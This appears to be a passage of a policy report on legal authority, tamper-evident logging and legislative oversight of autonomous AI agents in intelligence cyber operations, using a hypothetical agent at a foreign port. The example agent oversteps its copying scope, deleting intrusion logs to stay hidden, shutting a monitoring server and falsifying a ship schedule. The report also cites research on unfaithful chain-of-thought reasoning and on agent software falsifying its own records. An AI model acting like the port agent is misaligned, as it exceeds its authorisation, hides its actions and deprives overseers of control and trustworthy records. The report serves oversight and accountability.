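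NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, and rescinded its "associated guidance". That guidance included a framework for governing AI, so any restrictions the framework placed on malware that picks its own steps no longer bind agencies. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no rule on such malware. It ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex on sensitive issues, both due by 3 September. A lawyer reviewing the port agent should check both for a rule. NSPM-11 also gave officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, which could eventually define what an agency must show before it relies on a gate.

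### The legal interlock

In engineering, an interlock keeps a machine from running until a condition is met, like the switch that prevents a microwave from starting with its door open. Blycha and colleagues propose a "legal interlock" for AI agents as part of a larger design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. They object that ordinary access controls can determine what an agent can reach but not the authority under which it acts. At the port, an ordinary approval gate could confirm that a valid account had clicked "yes" without confirming that the account's owner had the authority to delay a ship.

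In the paper's design, a registry lists each agent and ties it to an identified legal person. The agent's authority comes from a "smart legal instrument", a legal document that is cryptographically linked to the agent and has clauses that software can evaluate. Software evaluates the instrument while the agent is running, and the interlock issues verdicts and records them. The instrument can also incorporate the statutes, regulations and court decisions that apply at the time of each act. The paper calls the ability to revoke the agent's authority altogether a "legal kill switch".

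For the port agent, the instrument could name the approving official and the four databases, permit only copying, and expire at hour 72. When the agent proposed at hour 70 to alter the schedule, the interlock would block the change because the instrument did not authorize it. If the CIA later wanted to delay ships, a clause could require a finding that covers the delay and names the CIA. This would guard against sending a request to someone who lacks the power to grant it.

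Software can mechanically check clauses that specify a date or a list of targets, but clauses that need interpretation are harder to enforce. The paper treats the first kind as deterministic and separates them from those that need "semantic evaluation", such as deciding whether a finding "covers" a two-day delay. If a model decides that, it is making the legal decision, as the classifier did in 49 cases out of 50. The design also needs real-world trials, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

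The paper includes defence use among the architecture's limits. In wartime, a commander would have to tell military targets from civilian ones (distinction) and decide whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). An interlock could prevent an agent from switching off a power station until a named commander had recorded both judgments. People should make these judgments, because no clause can settle in advance how much civilian harm a particular advantage justifies. A commander can judge a named target before launch, but if the agent then discovers that the power station also supplies a hospital, the earlier judgment no longer holds and the agent should stop.

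## Keeping a record that shows who authorised what

An inspector general will rely mainly on the operators' own log to find out who approved the false loading schedule and who had to be told about it, so officials have to decide before launch what the log will contain.

### What the log needs to contain

The agency might tell the inspector that an official authorised everything the agent did. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim unless it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would prove or disprove it, and who writes those records. To make its claim checkable, the agency might instead state that every command that changed the port's network between hours 0 and 72 fell within the approved scope.

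A single command outside the scope disproves that claim. Confirming it is harder, because the reviewer also needs evidence that no command is missing from the list. If the operators have lost a record the reviewer needs, Zhao proposes that the reviewer call the claim undecidable and name the missing record.

The inspector's questions lead to these fields:

| Field | What it should show | Who should write it |
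|---|---|---|
| Authority relied on | The statute, order or finding behind the operation | A lawyer, before launch |
| Approving official | Name, post and delegated power | The approval system |
| Approved scope | Targets, actions, effects and duration in force at the time | The approval system |
| Versions | The model, tools and permissions in use | The operators' software |
| Instructions | The exact text the agent received, including later messages | The operators' software |
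| Action | The command, its time and its target | A relay that the agent cannot control |
| Predicted effect | What the agent or a planner expected beforehand | Whoever made the prediction |
| Observed effect | What happened, and how and when the operators found out | Operators, from sources other than the agent |
| Classification | Collection, preparation, effects operation or disputed | A lawyer who did not approve the launch |
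| Decisions | Every approval, refusal and override, with the person's name | The approval system |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) would add to the record the documents an agent had read before it acted. At the port, that could show whether security staff had planted a file to lure the agent off its task. It also logs the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, so a reviewer can tell whether the model planned badly or a tool malfunctioned.

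### Sample entries for the port

If the NSA runs the agent, every entry starts with the same details: the agency's approval to collect signals intelligence, the official who signed it, a scope limited to copying from four cargo databases until hour 72, the software versions, and the instruction to track arms shipments by copying records. The rest differs:

| Field | Hour 30 | Hour 52 | Hour 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
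| Target | Login records | Monitoring server | Loading schedule |
| Command | Delete 41 entries (copy attached) | Shut down | Move one sailing date from the 14th to the 16th |
| Within approved scope? | No | No | No |
| Decision by a person | None | None | None |
| Agent's prediction | No effect on users | Alerts stop; cargo unaffected | Ship stays two more days |
| Observed at the time | Entries gone | Server stopped responding | New date saved |
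| Added later | Nothing | Cargo handling halted for six hours | Ship left two days late |
| Classification, added later | Collection | Disputed | Effects operation |

The later additions are new entries with their own times and writers, so nobody overwrites the original.

A reviewer can use the hour 30 entry to prove which lines the agent deleted, and the attached copy to check whether those lines recorded only the intrusion or something the port needed, such as customs inspections. The entry cannot prove that the agent would have been caught if it had not deleted them.

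The hour 52 entry proves that the agent shut the server down deliberately and that its prediction left out the cargo. Whether the operators could have foreseen the stoppage, or chose to prolong it, depends on what they knew at the time, so the log should also record when people read the agent's output.

The hour 70 entry gives both the true date and the false one, which makes the schedule easy to restore. It also shows that the command could work only if people at the port followed the false date. That fact is enough for the reviewer to classify the step without consulting the agent's reasons.

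The approval system's records must be complete for "None" in the decision row to prove that nobody approved the step. A recorded approval can also mislead. In an example Zhao constructed, a user clicks to confirm an email in an agent's chat window and the agent sends it, but the separate server that issues permissions has no permission covering that email. The click proves only that somebody using that account pressed a button. The log should therefore take approvals only from the approval system and record the exact command and target for each. Otherwise, someone could later mistake a supervisor's consent to silencing one alert for consent to shutting down the server.

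### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, any change to the text gives a different one, and in practice nobody can construct another text with a matching code. A hash chain links log entries by including in each one the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

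Here H is the hash function. If the log had only the three sample entries, the chain would work like this:

1. The software hashes the hour 30 entry and gets code A.
2. It adds A to the hour 52 entry, hashes the result and gets code B.
3. It adds B to the hour 70 entry, hashes the result and gets code C.
4. It sends C to the inspector general, who stores it.
5. A week later, somebody replaces "none" in the hour 52 entry with an official's name. The altered entry no longer produces B, but the hour 70 entry still contains B, so a check finds the mismatch.
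6. The forger can hide the mismatch by recalculating every later hash, but the chain then ends in a code other than C, and the inspector's copy exposes the forgery.

Without the copy in step 4, a forger who controls the whole log can rewrite it undetected. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Checking the chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only changes to the final event, which had no successor. They also produced ten alternative versions of the log, each internally consistent. Checking the chain alone revealed none of these, but comparing them with codes stored elsewhere revealed all ten.

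The more often the operators send out a code, the less recent history somebody could rewrite. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a similar log for robots, suggests sending one after every privileged action in high-risk uses. For the port agent, that would mean sending one after every command that changes anything. The code is 32 bytes long with a common hash function, and it reveals nothing about the operation if each entry includes a random number to prevent guessing. An inspector general could therefore hold the codes before receiving clearance to read the log.

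### Why an intact log can still be false

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including false entries and omissions. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software around an agent falsify its own record in 28 runs. The software left out a reply from the model in half of the runs and inserted an invented sentence in the rest. All 28 records passed the software's hash-chain check.

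Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs because it rejected some of the model's replies without recording either the replies or the rejections. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

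Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, one AI reader flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. All the AI readers also overestimated how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words, which matters if an inspector asks an AI system to summarise the log.

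The remedy in *Hearsay* is a separate program that records everything passing between the agent's software and the model, along with the processes and file changes on the machine. Comparing the two accounts shows items missing from either one. The comparison used rules fixed beforehand, and it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

The port operation can use only part of this remedy. The NSA can record the model's replies and route every command through a relay run by another office. But it cannot independently record what happens on the port's machines, so the relay would show that the shutdown command was sent, but not whether the cranes stopped. Evidence of the effect has to come from elsewhere, such as ship-tracking data or intercepted messages between port staff. If the agent runs inside the port's network, the NSA may not be able to route its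 commands through the relay either.

An AI company's own copies of the exchanges could provide another check on the record. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched. In a secret operation, though, those copies would leave information about the targets in the company's files. An agency could avoid this by running the model on its own classified computers, but it would then lose the company's copies as a check.

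### Proving when something happened

The times in the record matter because the President cannot approve a covert action after it has happened. Anyone who controls a computer can change its clock, so the operators should send each new hash to a timestamp service outside their unit. The service returns a signed statement of when it received the hash. *NovaFabric* (2026) attaches such timestamps to its records of agent runs.

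A timestamp proves only that an entry existed by the stamped time. If an official writes at hour 76 that she gave approval at hour 69, the timestamp does not prove that she did, but it shows the seven-hour delay in recording it. The software can also copy each signed reply into the next entry, which shows that the entry came after the reply. With a timestamp every ten minutes, a reviewer can place each entry within roughly a ten-minute window.

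### When several agents share the work

Suppose the main agent tells a sub-agent to "keep access open", and the sub-agent shuts down the server. The main agent's log then contains only a harmless request. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme, the sub-agent's log entry would also record which agent made the request, the hash of that request in the main agent's log, and the authority the main agent passed on. A reviewer could follow these links back to the official's approval.

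The legal architecture that Blycha and colleagues propose links records in a similar way. For each event it governs, the interlock adds a record to an event chain, giving the AI system's identity, the legal clause and version applied, the verdict, the time and a hash of the data. Sub-agents' acts go on the same chain, and the records survive even if a sub-agent exists for only thirty seconds. The chain also ties each approval to a named person, though it cannot show how carefully that person thought about it.

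The full sequence of steps may reveal more than any single step. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* makes this point about the Chinese campaign of 2025, and adds that attackers could split their work among several AI companies so that none of them sees the whole operation. An agency that uses models from several suppliers would have to combine the logs itself, and should number the entries centrally because the machines' clocks may not match.

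### The agent's own account of its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought. At hour 70 the agent might write that it was correcting an error in the schedule, or that it was holding the ship to gain two days of tracking. Either statement may differ from what produced the command.

Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether it changes the model's answer. In a typical failure described in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the model switches to the answer in a misleading hint, but its written reasoning barely changes and never mentions the hint. In 2025 research cited by *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models acknowledged using a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes older models that justified wrong answers at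 length without mentioning the bias in the prompt that had led to them.

However, a model probably needs written reasoning to carry out a 70-hour intrusion, even if it may not need any to answer a multiple-choice question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. That makes an agent's long plans somewhat better evidence than its one-line explanation of a single command. But the reasoning can leave things out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found actions that a reader could not have predicted from the reasoning, even though the model had stated nothing false.

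The problem persists in newer models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning. Astra was also much better than two earlier models at controlling what its reasoning contains. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. Anthropic's audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, but less in its more powerful models. No leading developer publishes a full set of tests for the ways reasoning can mislead.

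The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping because it can alert people to trouble. OpenAI says its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in if it had been running. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their log, partly because suppliers may forbid customers to record it. A government with enough bargaining power should insist on the unedited text, store it in a separate field and label it as the agent's own account.

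### What this means for a test of purpose

The primary purpose exception depends on what officials intended, and even an honest record of the agent's reasoning cannot establish that. If the record is unreliable, an agency can also quote it to support almost any label for the operation.

A reviewer should therefore give more weight to evidence the agent did not write: the tasking order, the test results officials saw before launch, what the operators read during the operation, and what they did next. For hour 70, the reviewer should give more weight to what the false date could achieve than to the agent's sentence about correcting an error.

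The agent's reasoning is more useful to a reviewer when the agent admits to disruption than when it denies it, because the agency has no interest in inventing an admission. The reviewer should still look for confirmation. If only the agent's reasoning supports the exception, the reviewer should find that the record does not establish the purpose. The statute does not specify who should bear the consequences of that gap, but an overseer could reasonably put them on the agency, which chose the agent and designed the log.

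### The conflict with secrecy

A full log is also a full description of a secret operation. If the port's security staff found it on one of their machines, they would learn what the agent copied and perhaps who sent it. Encryption would hide the contents but not the presence of an unexplained file. The operators have several options:

| Option | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Store the log on the port's machines | Logging continues without a connection | Defenders may find, alter or delete it |
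| Send each entry home immediately | The operators hold a nearly complete record | Regular traffic may expose the agent |
| Send entries home in batches | Fewer transmissions | A failure loses everything since the last batch |
| Send hashes immediately and entries later | Nobody can rewrite waiting entries unnoticed | Some traffic remains, and hashes cannot restore lost entries |
| Run the agent on the operators' own computers | The log never enters the port's network | The agent needs a working connection throughout |

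If the agent sent its records in a batch every 12 hours, the operators would receive the record of the shutdown at hour 60. If the port's staff wiped the agent at hour 71, the operators would lose every entry made since hour 60, including the one for the false schedule. The operators could shorten the interval, or have the agent send its records before it runs any command that changes the target. For a collection task, running the agent on the operators' own computers seems the best choice.

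In a fictional rescue mission that Blycha and colleagues describe, a drone beyond radio contact stores its records and sends them when the link comes back. An agent on an air-gapped network is also cut off, but it may never regain a link, so officials should assume before launch that they may never see its log.

Secrecy can also prevent domestic reviewers from seeing the log. Agencies divide highly classified material into compartments, each open only to people on an access list, and an inspector with a high clearance may still not be on the list for the port operation. The simplest remedy is to add a named member of the inspector general's staff to the list before launch. This gives one more person access, but it prevents the unit under investigation from deciding afterwards whether anyone may investigate.

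Agencies could also release individual entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event under its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive three keys. The agency might pick the three least awkward events. The design reduces this risk by leaving basic details such as the time and the tool unencrypted, so the auditor can see that other events exist and ask for them. But even those details could be secret in an intelligence operation.

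Blycha and colleagues suggest an encrypted recording that people may open only on terms agreed in advance. They compare it to a cockpit voice recorder, which investigators normally use only after an accident or serious incident. For the port agent, the terms could let the inspector general open the recording whenever the agent exceeds its approved scope, and the operating unit should not hold the only key.

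### How long to keep the log, and who may read it

If the agency deletes the log after 90 days, it could be gone before its reviewers know it exists. The quarterly briefing on a military operation and the full committees' access to a restricted finding may both come later than that. The agency should keep the log at least until the agent's access has ended and every review is complete. Keeping it for several years would be safer for any operation that exceeded its scope.

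Keeping the log for a long time conflicts with the rules that protect Americans, because the copied cargo records may name American companies whose data the agency has to delete. The log should therefore store a hash of each copied file, and the agency should keep the file itself elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that keeps an agent's permissions and log off the machine the agent runs on, handles sensitive details inside the log by erasing the encrypted contents of old entries but keeping their hashes, so the chain can still be verified. It also logs the erasure. Erasing an entry removes evidence along with the private data, so the inspector general should have to agree before anyone erases an entry under review.

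Operators need to read the log during the operation, but they should not be able to edit it. Lawyers, the inspector general and cleared committee staff need access afterwards, and the system should record everyone who opens the log.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) gives a state's cyber weapon full marks for auditing if a body outside the deploying unit can review its retained logs. This standard is weak, since another office of the NSA would qualify. An inspector general who can report to Congress is a stronger check.

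### Comparing the proposals

In Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, a list of safeguards for the programme that lets private companies hack criminal groups includes "detailed, timely, and tamper-proof logging". No log is tamper-proof, and the published designs at best make tampering evident. They differ mainly in who holds the evidence that the operators cannot change:

| Proposal | What it records | Evidence outside the agent's control | Main weakness at the port |
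|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Model traffic and activity on the machine | A separate ledger, and perhaps the AI company's copies | Cannot cover the port's own machines |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Eight fields for each action, without reasoning | Hashes on a public blockchain | Misses actions that bypass the recorder |
| Blycha and colleagues | The legal clause, verdict and any named approver | An event chain held away from the agent | Covers only events that reach the interlock |
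| *aiAuthZ* | Every login and decision on a tool request | A hash in outside storage | Does not show what happened to users |

A public blockchain suits organisations that do not trust each other and have no neutral party to hold the hashes. An agency has an inspector general who can hold them, and regular public postings might reveal when the agency was busy. The hashes must still leave the operating unit. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log run by the operator still requires everyone to trust the operator.

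Logging an event takes little time or storage, so neither is a good excuse for keeping a poor log. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. At one action a second, a 70-hour operation would produce 252,000 events and about 129 megabytes, not counting separately stored contents. The main expense is the staff outside the operating unit who run the relay, hold the hashes and find out what happened at the port.

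## Informing the legislature: foreign models and proposed changes

A good log lets an inspector general reconstruct how the loading schedule became false, but legislators will hear about it only if an official is allowed or required to tell them. The notice American officials give legislators depends on whether the operation was collection, covert action or military activity, and one agent can do some of each. Canada and Britain have different arrangements. Canada authorises spying and attacking in separate documents, although one agency does both, while Britain has put military and intelligence staff into a single force.

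### Canada's two kinds of authorisation

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's counterpart to the NSA, collects foreign signals intelligence and carries out cyber operations. In Canadian law, an "active cyber operation" aims to disrupt, influence or interfere with the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign people, groups or states. Under Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019), the Minister of National Defence authorises intelligence collection and active cyber operations in separate documents.

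Each document also needs somebody else's agreement. A foreign intelligence authorisation takes effect only once the Intelligence Commissioner approves it in writing. Lux Ex Umbra's *What the overseer saw* (2026), a blog post about the Commissioner's decisions, describes this oversight as quasi-judicial. The Commissioner has no role in approving active operations, but the Minister of Foreign Affairs must request or consent to them. In its annual report for 2025–26, the Communications Security Establishment calls this a "two-key" system. The difference makes some sense, because collection can pick up Canadians' private messages, while an attack can damage relations with another country.

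Other sections of the Government of Canada's Act set the time limits and reports:

| | Foreign intelligence | Active cyber operation |
|---|---|---|
| Second approval | Intelligence Commissioner | Minister of Foreign Affairs |
| May CSE acquire information? | Yes | Only under a separate authorisation that permits it |
| May CSE modify, disrupt or delete things? | Yes | Yes |
| Express ban on causing death or injury, intentionally or by criminal negligence | No | Yes |
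| Urgent cases | Up to five days without the Commissioner | The foreign minister may consent orally and confirm in writing |
| Longest first term | One year | One year |
| Who hears of a significant change in the facts | The defence minister, then the Commissioner | The defence minister, then the review agency |
| Report on the outcome, within 90 days of expiry | To the defence minister, with copies to the Commissioner and the review agency | To the defence minister, with a copy to the review agency |

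### When a Canadian agent does both

Under the Act, the Minister may authorise an active operation only if any information CSE acquires during it will be covered by a separate authorisation for intelligence or cybersecurity work.

Canadian law is much less clear about a spy who also attacks. An intelligence authorisation may let CSE modify, disrupt or delete "anything" on the global network, and do whatever is reasonably necessary to stay hidden. An authorisation for an active operation permits almost the same acts, except acquiring information. The main difference is which part of CSE's mandate an action furthers, so the Canadian rule depends on purpose, much like the American one.

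Suppose CSE runs the port agent under an intelligence authorisation that includes the whole list. The authorisation would cover the log deletion at hour 30, and it might well cover the server shutdown at hour 52 if there was no quieter way to stay hidden. The schedule change at hour 70 is better seen as an active operation, which the foreign minister never agreed to, because delaying a ship interferes with foreign activities. A lawyer could still argue that "modifying" the schedule furthered collection. If the shutdown had made a crane drop its load, the ban on causing injury would not have applied, because it covers only cyber operations, not intelligence work.

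CSE might hold both authorisations at once. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent expert body, examined the first authorisations for active and defensive operations, which were valid until August 2020. Its *Communications Security Establishment’s Governance of Active and Defensive Cyber Operations* reports that CSE's policy lets collection and cyber operations run at the same time under different authorisations. With both, an agent could lawfully copy records and delay ships in one task, provided the active authorisation covered the delay.

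That condition may be too easy to meet. NSIRA complained that one permitted class of activity, interfering with elements of the global information infrastructure, could describe nearly anything done in cyberspace. The authorisations typically identified the target only as a "foreign actor". The applications to the Minister gave more detail about techniques, but applications do not authorise anything, and their examples were not exhaustive. Such an authorisation has the same weakness as a vague American finding, since CSE's lawyers could later interpret it broadly enough to cover the false schedule.

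The small number of Canadian authorisations suggests that they remain broad. CSE had 13 in 2025–26, of which nine went through the Commissioner and four were for cyber operations. According to Lux Ex Umbra, three intelligence authorisations a year probably cover all of CSE's foreign collection that would otherwise break Canadian law or intrude on Canadians' privacy. Much of the substantive decision-making therefore happens inside CSE, where groups of directors and directors general approve plans for cyber operations.

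The Act also requires each authorisation to specify the persons, or classes of persons, who may carry out the activities. An AI agent is not a person, so the natural reading is that its operators carry out its actions. This reading is easier to accept when the operators chose the action than when they learn of it afterwards from a log.

### Who reviews Canadian operations

The Commissioner sometimes enforces the boundaries between authorisations. In 2024 he rejected part of an intelligence authorisation because some of the support work it covered also served activities under other authorisations. The following year CSE left that work out of its application, and Lux Ex Umbra suggests it reappeared in a different one. But he does not see authorisations for active operations, so he cannot enforce the boundary between intelligence and active operations, which is the one that matters most at the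 port.

NSIRA reviews both kinds of work after the event. Its second review of cyber operations, *Review of Communications Security Establishment (CSE)’s Active and Defensive Cyber Operations*, included four detailed case studies and found the operations lawful. However, CSE's applications had not clearly explained how a cyber operation could lead to collection under a separate authorisation. The port agent moves in the opposite direction, from collection to a cyber operation, but the minister still signs one authorisation without learning how CSE will combine it with the other, and with an autonomous agent CSE may not know either.

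Canadian legislators are in a weaker position than NSIRA. The Government of Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017) created a committee of up to 11 security-cleared members, whom the Prime Minister recommends for appointment. The committee may review any national security activity, even one still under way, unless the responsible minister determines that reviewing an ongoing operation would harm national security. The minister must give reasons, and must tell the committee that it may proceed once the operation is over. This right to review is broad, but CSE sends its outcome reports to NSIRA and not to the committee, which might never learn about the port operation.

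The Canadian Armed Forces' cyber operations are authorised differently, by the government or Cabinet during a mission, according to an answer recorded on openparliament.ca. Many members of the military's cyber command also work inside CSE's operations, so Canadian overseers, like American ones, have to establish whose authority an agent was running under.

### Britain's warrants and its joint force

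British ministers can approve collection and effects under different laws or, in some cases, the same one. King's College London's *The ethics of offensive cyber* says senior ministers authorise interference with equipment under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A targeted equipment interference warrant under the 2016 Act permits interference to obtain communications or other information. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must normally approve the minister's decision before the warrant takes effect.

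By contrast, section 7 of the 1994 Act lets a minister authorise acts abroad by Britain's foreign intelligence agencies that would otherwise be unlawful in Britain, and it does not limit those acts to obtaining information. The minister does not need a judge's approval first. The 2016 Act requires its own warrant only if the intrusion has a connection with the British Islands, so an agency could also use section 7 to copy records from a foreign port.

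Britain's National Cyber Force, created in 2020, carries out effects operations. Its *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) explains that its staff come from the Ministry of Defence, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). Once planned growth is complete, defence and the intelligence agencies will each supply about half. Everyone works under one command. According to Parallel Parliament's *National Cyber Force* (2025), its head is a two-star military officer or a senior civil servant, and in October 2025 was an air vice-marshal.

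The force operates daily against criminals, terrorists and states, and generally does not acknowledge its operations. It seeks what it calls "cognitive effect", which includes making adversaries doubt their own data. Quietly altering a schedule would suit that approach, though a minister would have to approve it. ITPro's *UK’s offensive hacking force plans to scale operations to meet government's demands* confirms that the force needs ministerial approval and works under the 1994 and 2016 Acts, among others.

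If one British agent both copies records and delays a ship, the legal outcome depends on which document authorises it. An equipment interference warrant would not comfortably cover the false schedule, because changing a sailing date obtains no information by itself. A section 7 authorisation might cover everything, since a minister can describe the permitted acts broadly enough to include copying records, hiding and delaying cargo. In that case, the agent's shift from spying to attacking would have no legal consequence.

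This would spare operators from having to reclassify the operation at hour 70, and no department could pick a convenient label to escape another's rules. But nothing would prompt a second decision. When an American agency wants to go from copying data to disrupting systems, somebody must at least ask whether it needs a finding or a new military order. Under a broad British authorisation, the only safeguard is the wording that the minister signed. Because the force has mixed staff, an overseer also cannot infer the type of operation from who carried it out.

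### What British overseers can see

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, reviews the use of both Acts afterwards. The UK government's *National Security Data Protection and Investigatory Powers Framework* calls the independent oversight of these powers "unprecedented". However, the Commissioner's reports go to the Prime Minister, and Parliament normally sees them without the sensitive parts.

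Parliament's oversight body is the Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both Houses. According to the committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), its work extends to Defence Intelligence in the Ministry of Defence. Malik and colleagues add that the committee's memorandum of understanding with the Prime Minister has included the National Cyber Force since 2020.

Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee may examine a particular operation on its own initiative only if both it and the Prime Minister are satisfied that the matter is of significant national interest and not part of an ongoing operation. The Prime Minister may also ask the committee to consider a matter, and an agency or department may volunteer information. A minister could therefore tell the committee about the false schedule the same day, but no deadline requires anyone to do so.

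The committee also lacks resources. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) refers to the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resourcing and remit, although it welcomes the first signs of change. In an April 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026) page, a minister said the Cabinet Office had agreed to the budget and resource increase the committee had requested. More staff would help the committee understand an agent's log, but it would still depend on others to provide the log.

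### Limits in Australia, Germany and France

Malik and colleagues compare the statutes of other democracies, which restrict their committees in different ways. Australia's law excludes particular operations "that have been, are being or are proposed to be undertaken", so its committee cannot review the port operation even years later. France's law denies its committee information about ongoing operations and the instructions that public authorities gave for them.

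Germany's control panel oversees the foreign, domestic and military intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units. The government must inform the panel about the services' work, but it may withhold information that falls within the core of executive responsibility. German law separately requires the Bundestag's consent before the armed forces deploy abroad on armed operations. It is unsettled whether this requirement covers an operation conducted only in networks.

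| Country | Could legislators learn of the false schedule while the operation continues? |
|---|---|
| United States | Yes, if one of the notice duties applies |
| Canada | Yes, if they know to ask and the minister does not object |
| Britain | Only if the Prime Minister asks them to look or the government volunteers it |
| Germany | Perhaps, if an intelligence service ran the agent |
| France | No |
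| Australia | No, and the committee could not review it afterwards either |

### A notice within 72 hours

The October 2026 paper by Malik and colleagues bases a proposal on this comparison. It scores six oversight bodies, in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, on whether each has a statutory right to secret material, can compel evidence, can meet in closed session, can publish findings, and has a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations. Every body except India's defence committee passes on secret material and closed sessions, though Germany's passes with some qualification.

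The paper then argues that this good result is misleading, because a general right to secret material is useless if the same statute excludes the operation in question. By its count, at most one of the six, the pair of US intelligence committees, could lawfully be told about a particular ongoing operation today, and only if it falls under Title 50.

The count is a little too strict about Britain because it leaves out the government's power to volunteer information. Britain passes a test of whether a committee may lawfully receive a notice, but fails the more useful test of whether anyone must send one. The paper checked its scoring with three copies of a language model, which all agreed on 30 of 36 scores and also found one eligible body. They too answered "no" for Britain, but copies of one model can share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence about the law.

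Under the proposal, a government would notify a designated committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would do the following:

- confirm that officials had established who deployed the system and who was in command;
- confirm that somebody had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate; and
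- identify the targets and the foreseeable side effects, without the underlying secret evidence.

The committee could question the officials who did the internal review in a closed session and later publish a redacted summary. The responsible minister could postpone the committee's full review while the operation ran, but would have to give reasons and lift the postponement when the operation ended.

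That last feature comes from Canada's rule on ongoing operations. The Canadian model is less complete than Malik and colleagues suggest, because another section of Canada's Act lets a minister refuse to release "special operational information" on national security grounds. The minister must explain the refusal to the committee and to NSIRA, but the refusal does not end automatically when the operation does. If a country copied both rules, its review could start on time while the minister still withheld important documents.

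The paper also examines three campaigns: Stuxnet (which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme), Russia's NotPetya malware and China's Volt Typhoon. It finds no legislative review before any of them. These cases give the proposal little support. Two were run by governments that would be very unlikely to adopt it, and the authorisation for Stuxnet is still secret, so members of Congress may have heard about it despite the lack of a public record.

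### Trying the proposal on the port

The proposal would work badly at the port unless its trigger changed. The official authorised copying, which many lawyers would not call an offensive operation, so no notice would be due. The duty to notify should depend on what the agent's permissions and tools let it do, so an agent that can stop a server would require notice even if nobody intends it to do so.

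If the duty did apply, the notice was due 72 hours after the official signed. If she signed at hour 0, it was due at hour 72, two hours after the agent falsified the schedule. If she signed a day before launch, it was due at hour 48, shortly before the shutdown. In both cases, an honest notice based on what officials knew at signing would describe copying from four databases and no expected side effects. The committee would learn that an autonomous agent was operating in a foreign port, which is useful, but it would need a second notice to learn that the agent had begun to interfere with ships.

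### What survives the omission of section 395

In the United States, the Secretary of Defense must report certain kill-or-capture missions to Congress within 48 hours, whereas military cyber operations are covered in one briefing a quarter. Malik and colleagues contrast these rules and conclude that no congressional overseer sees a record of any individual cyber deployment.

The contrast as they state it is wrong, because section 395 of Title 10 has required written notice of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours since before the paper appeared. Leaving out section 395 also affects their count, since the congressional defense committees can lawfully receive notice of a particular operation under Title 10. Chesney views Congress more favourably. He thinks it has worked effectively with the executive, with little public attention, to build a legal framework for military cyber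 operations.

A narrower version of the argument still holds, because section 395 applies only above a certain level of risk and does not cover most accidental effects. Its notification period also starts with the operation, not the authorisation, and it makes no distinction between steps chosen by a person and steps chosen by a program. A low-risk operation by an agent with dangerous permissions could therefore run for weeks before any legislator heard of it.

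The omission also affects the paper's proposed remedy, which is to amend section 484, the quarterly briefing requirement, so that officials report each deployment separately. Section 395 is a better place for the change because it already requires written notice, sets a short deadline and lists the recipients. Congress could extend it to require notice of any agent able to alter its target, and of any serious unintended effects. The deadline would run from authorisation in the first case and from discovery in the second. The law would also require monitoring, so that discovery does not depend on luck.

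### Notices about systems, failures and shared operations

A committee could also hear about the agent before anyone has chosen a target. Just Security's article on AI and private cyber operations proposes that senior officials certify an AI system as fit for the August 2026 contractor programme, and that political leaders decide whether its use is appropriate. The government would then notify the congressional committees on defence, intelligence, justice, homeland security and foreign affairs of the decision, whether yes or no, and explain the reasoning.

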